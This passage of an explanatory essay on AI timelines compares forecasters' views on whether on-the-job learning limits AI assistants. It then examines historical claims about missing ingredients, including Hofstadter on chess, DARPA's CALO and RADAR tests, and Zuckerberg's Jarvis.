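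An *AI 2027* co-author, whose scenario describes very rapid AI progress, replied under the June essay that learning was "our only serious disagreement". The co-author put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, and expected research to speed up once AI could program better than any person. An innovation otherwise likely to come in 2032 would then arrive later in the year AI reached that level. The two forecasters agreed fairly well on what was missing but disagreed about how fast developers could supply it.

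By November 2026, Patel had largely come to accept this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that by 2030 it would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

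Mathematics did a lot to change Patel's mind, because AI had gone from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He argued that AI research suits these abilities even better, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas a company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. The company can therefore benefit from trying thousands of combinations of known ideas. Patel's example is the transformer, which the researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas. If that is typical, the parts of a better learning algorithm for assistants may already be published. Patel also cited METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration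 was probably due to AI.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still held that weak learning makes current models less productive, and said of GPT-6 that "it can't be my video editor". In terms of the invented example, he kept the same weights but moved from the slower-research column to the faster-research column.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a score that a system can't cheat. Patel replied that researchers already have good scores, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second is closer to what an assistant needs. But a game produces a score automatically and may be over in an afternoon, while it takes months to find out whether an assistant has adapted to one employer. Simulated employers would be quicker, if they changed their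 minds and forgot to mention things as real ones do. Research on adapting to an employer may therefore speed up less than the rest.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, predicts in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, and that this will make experiments much easier. But he doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". If lasting learning needs a different kind of model, faster engineering might not bring it much closer.

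### Longer waits, mostly for other reasons

Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI and now at Google DeepMind, has long expected slower progress, though his dates have also moved closer. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, his median was 40 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, said four years. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

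Hardly any of Erdil's 2025 argument concerned learning on the job. He estimated that jobs that people could do from home pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If chip-maker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its average rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years, but such rapid growth usually slows down. He also thought that AI research needs real-world data and computing power for experiments, as well as clever researchers, so a million extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for data and computing power.

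Erdil's last argument was that automating all remote work would take an enormous amount of computing. He wrote that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks that take many steps. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that human brains do well. He mentioned that models need more examples than people do, but only to support his estimate of the computing required.

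If an experiment showed that an assistant with ordinary notes keeps improving all year, as a person does, it would remove the main reason for Patel's 2032 date but hardly change Erdil's 2040 date. A human-level personal assistant could arrive long before 2040 without proving Erdil wrong, because his date is for the automation of all work, not just one occupation.

In the same November conversation, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil attributed the difference mainly to their disagreement over whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research without more chips and data. Kokotajlo expected that after full automation of AI research, weaknesses such as needing so many examples would "melt away relatively quickly".

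Kokotajlo's written forecasts don't start from learning on the job either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their favourite method extrapolates how long *u* − 1 takes to double, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. A rise in *u* from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling, and so does a rise from 2 to 3. Learning on the job would affect this forecast only by changing how fast the engineers work.

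Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is closer to the Patel of 2025. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, reports his view that agents would need about a decade to work like an employee or an intern. Karpathy named the lack of continual learning as one obstacle, along with limited intelligence and poor use of computers. Long lists like this are hard to turn into a date. If an agent needs four separate advances, each with a 70% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all four is

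0.7⁴ ≈ 24%.

This assumes the advances are independent. If automated research would deliver all of them or none, the chance is 70%. Much of the difference between Karpathy's caution and Kokotajlo's confidence could come from this assumption alone.

### Earlier claims about missing ingredients

People have often said that machines couldn't do a task without some ability they lacked. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. That one machine was enough to show that playing chess at this level doesn't require general intelligence.

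CALO, an assistant project on which Viv's Adam Cheyer had worked, was part of the Personalized Assistant that Learns, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, the programme lasted five years, cost $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers. DARPA hoped for software that could adapt "without the need for constant reprogramming". A speaker told a DARPA audience in 2004 that "learning is central to making the system cognitive".

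The programme tested every year whether learning helped. *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) describes the test for RADAR, CALO's sister project. Volunteers took over from a conference planner and dealt with a crisis that upset the schedule of a four-day event with more than 130 talks and posters. They had to move sessions to other rooms, rearrange the catering and answer email. Some used ordinary office software, some used RADAR without what it had learned, and some used RADAR with what it had learned.

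Only "learning in the wild", or learning through ordinary use, counted. If a programmer loaded a list of all the rooms on campus, both versions of RADAR got the list. If RADAR determined that the size of one room mattered and asked the user for it, only the learning version kept the answer. The researchers also planned to compare RADAR, by its fourth year, with a person who had ordinary software and a human assistant. *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System with Humans in the Loop* reported in 2007 that learning had improved people's overall performance. This is good evidence that learning was useful, but the test was not designed to show that it was necessary.

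In *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, Yorke-Smith describes how hard it was for CALO's own evaluators to collect enough data on a system that was not yet fully working or in everyday use.

SRI then used this work to create Siri, which became a separate company in 2007. Siri reached the public even though, as its founders later complained, it could do only what somebody had programmed it to do. A popular assistant therefore didn't need the learning that DARPA had considered central, though a human-level one might. Some of that learning now happens in another form. Today's assistants get most of their general knowledge from training before release, and would save the size of the room in a note.

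Mark Zuckerberg's claim is the closest to this dispute. In *Mark Zuckerberg Introduces His Smart Butler, Jarvis, to the World* (2016), he described spending about 100 hours on an assistant for his home. It could learn that "family room" and "living room" meant the same place, and which songs counted as light. But he doubted that even 1,000 more hours would produce an assistant able to teach itself entirely new skills, "unless I made some fundamental breakthrough". He wrote that nobody knew how to get a computer to take an idea from one field and apply it in a completely different one.

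The transformer appeared the next year, and language models built on it can now do much of this. An agent can research an unfamiliar task and write itself a skill, sometimes one as good as an expert's. So Zuckerberg was probably right that a breakthrough had to come first. But he seems to have expected it to come from understanding "how learning works", and it came mostly from training large networks on huge amounts of text, with much less understanding than he had hoped. The breakthrough also didn't require assistants to redesign their own learning algorithms. His prediction was fairly safe, because "some fundamental breakthrough" could describe almost anything that worked.

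Some of Jarvis's limitations had nothing to do with intelligence. Connecting the lights, music and doors was much more complicated than Zuckerberg expected. He also had to find a toaster from the 1950s, because few others let anyone push the bread down while the power is off.

It is tempting to conclude from these cases that claims about missing ingredients are usually wrong, and to put less weight on self-rewriting for that reason. But three cases are too few. Even if they were a random sample, and in none of them had the ingredient proved necessary in the form people expected, the true share of claims that come out right could still be as high as 63%, since

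(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 5%.

The three claims are not a random sample either. People remember Hofstadter's guess because it was so clearly wrong. Someone who said in 1995 that a voice assistant would need much better speech recognition would have been right, but few people would remember it. The claims also differ in kind. Hofstadter's was about winning a game, DARPA's was partly about what to call "cognitive", and Zuckerberg's was about what one programmer could build at home. To estimate how often such claims turn out to be right, researchers would have to collect claims made before anyone knew the outcome, including forgotten ones. Each claim would have to define the ingredient and the feat well enough to judge later.
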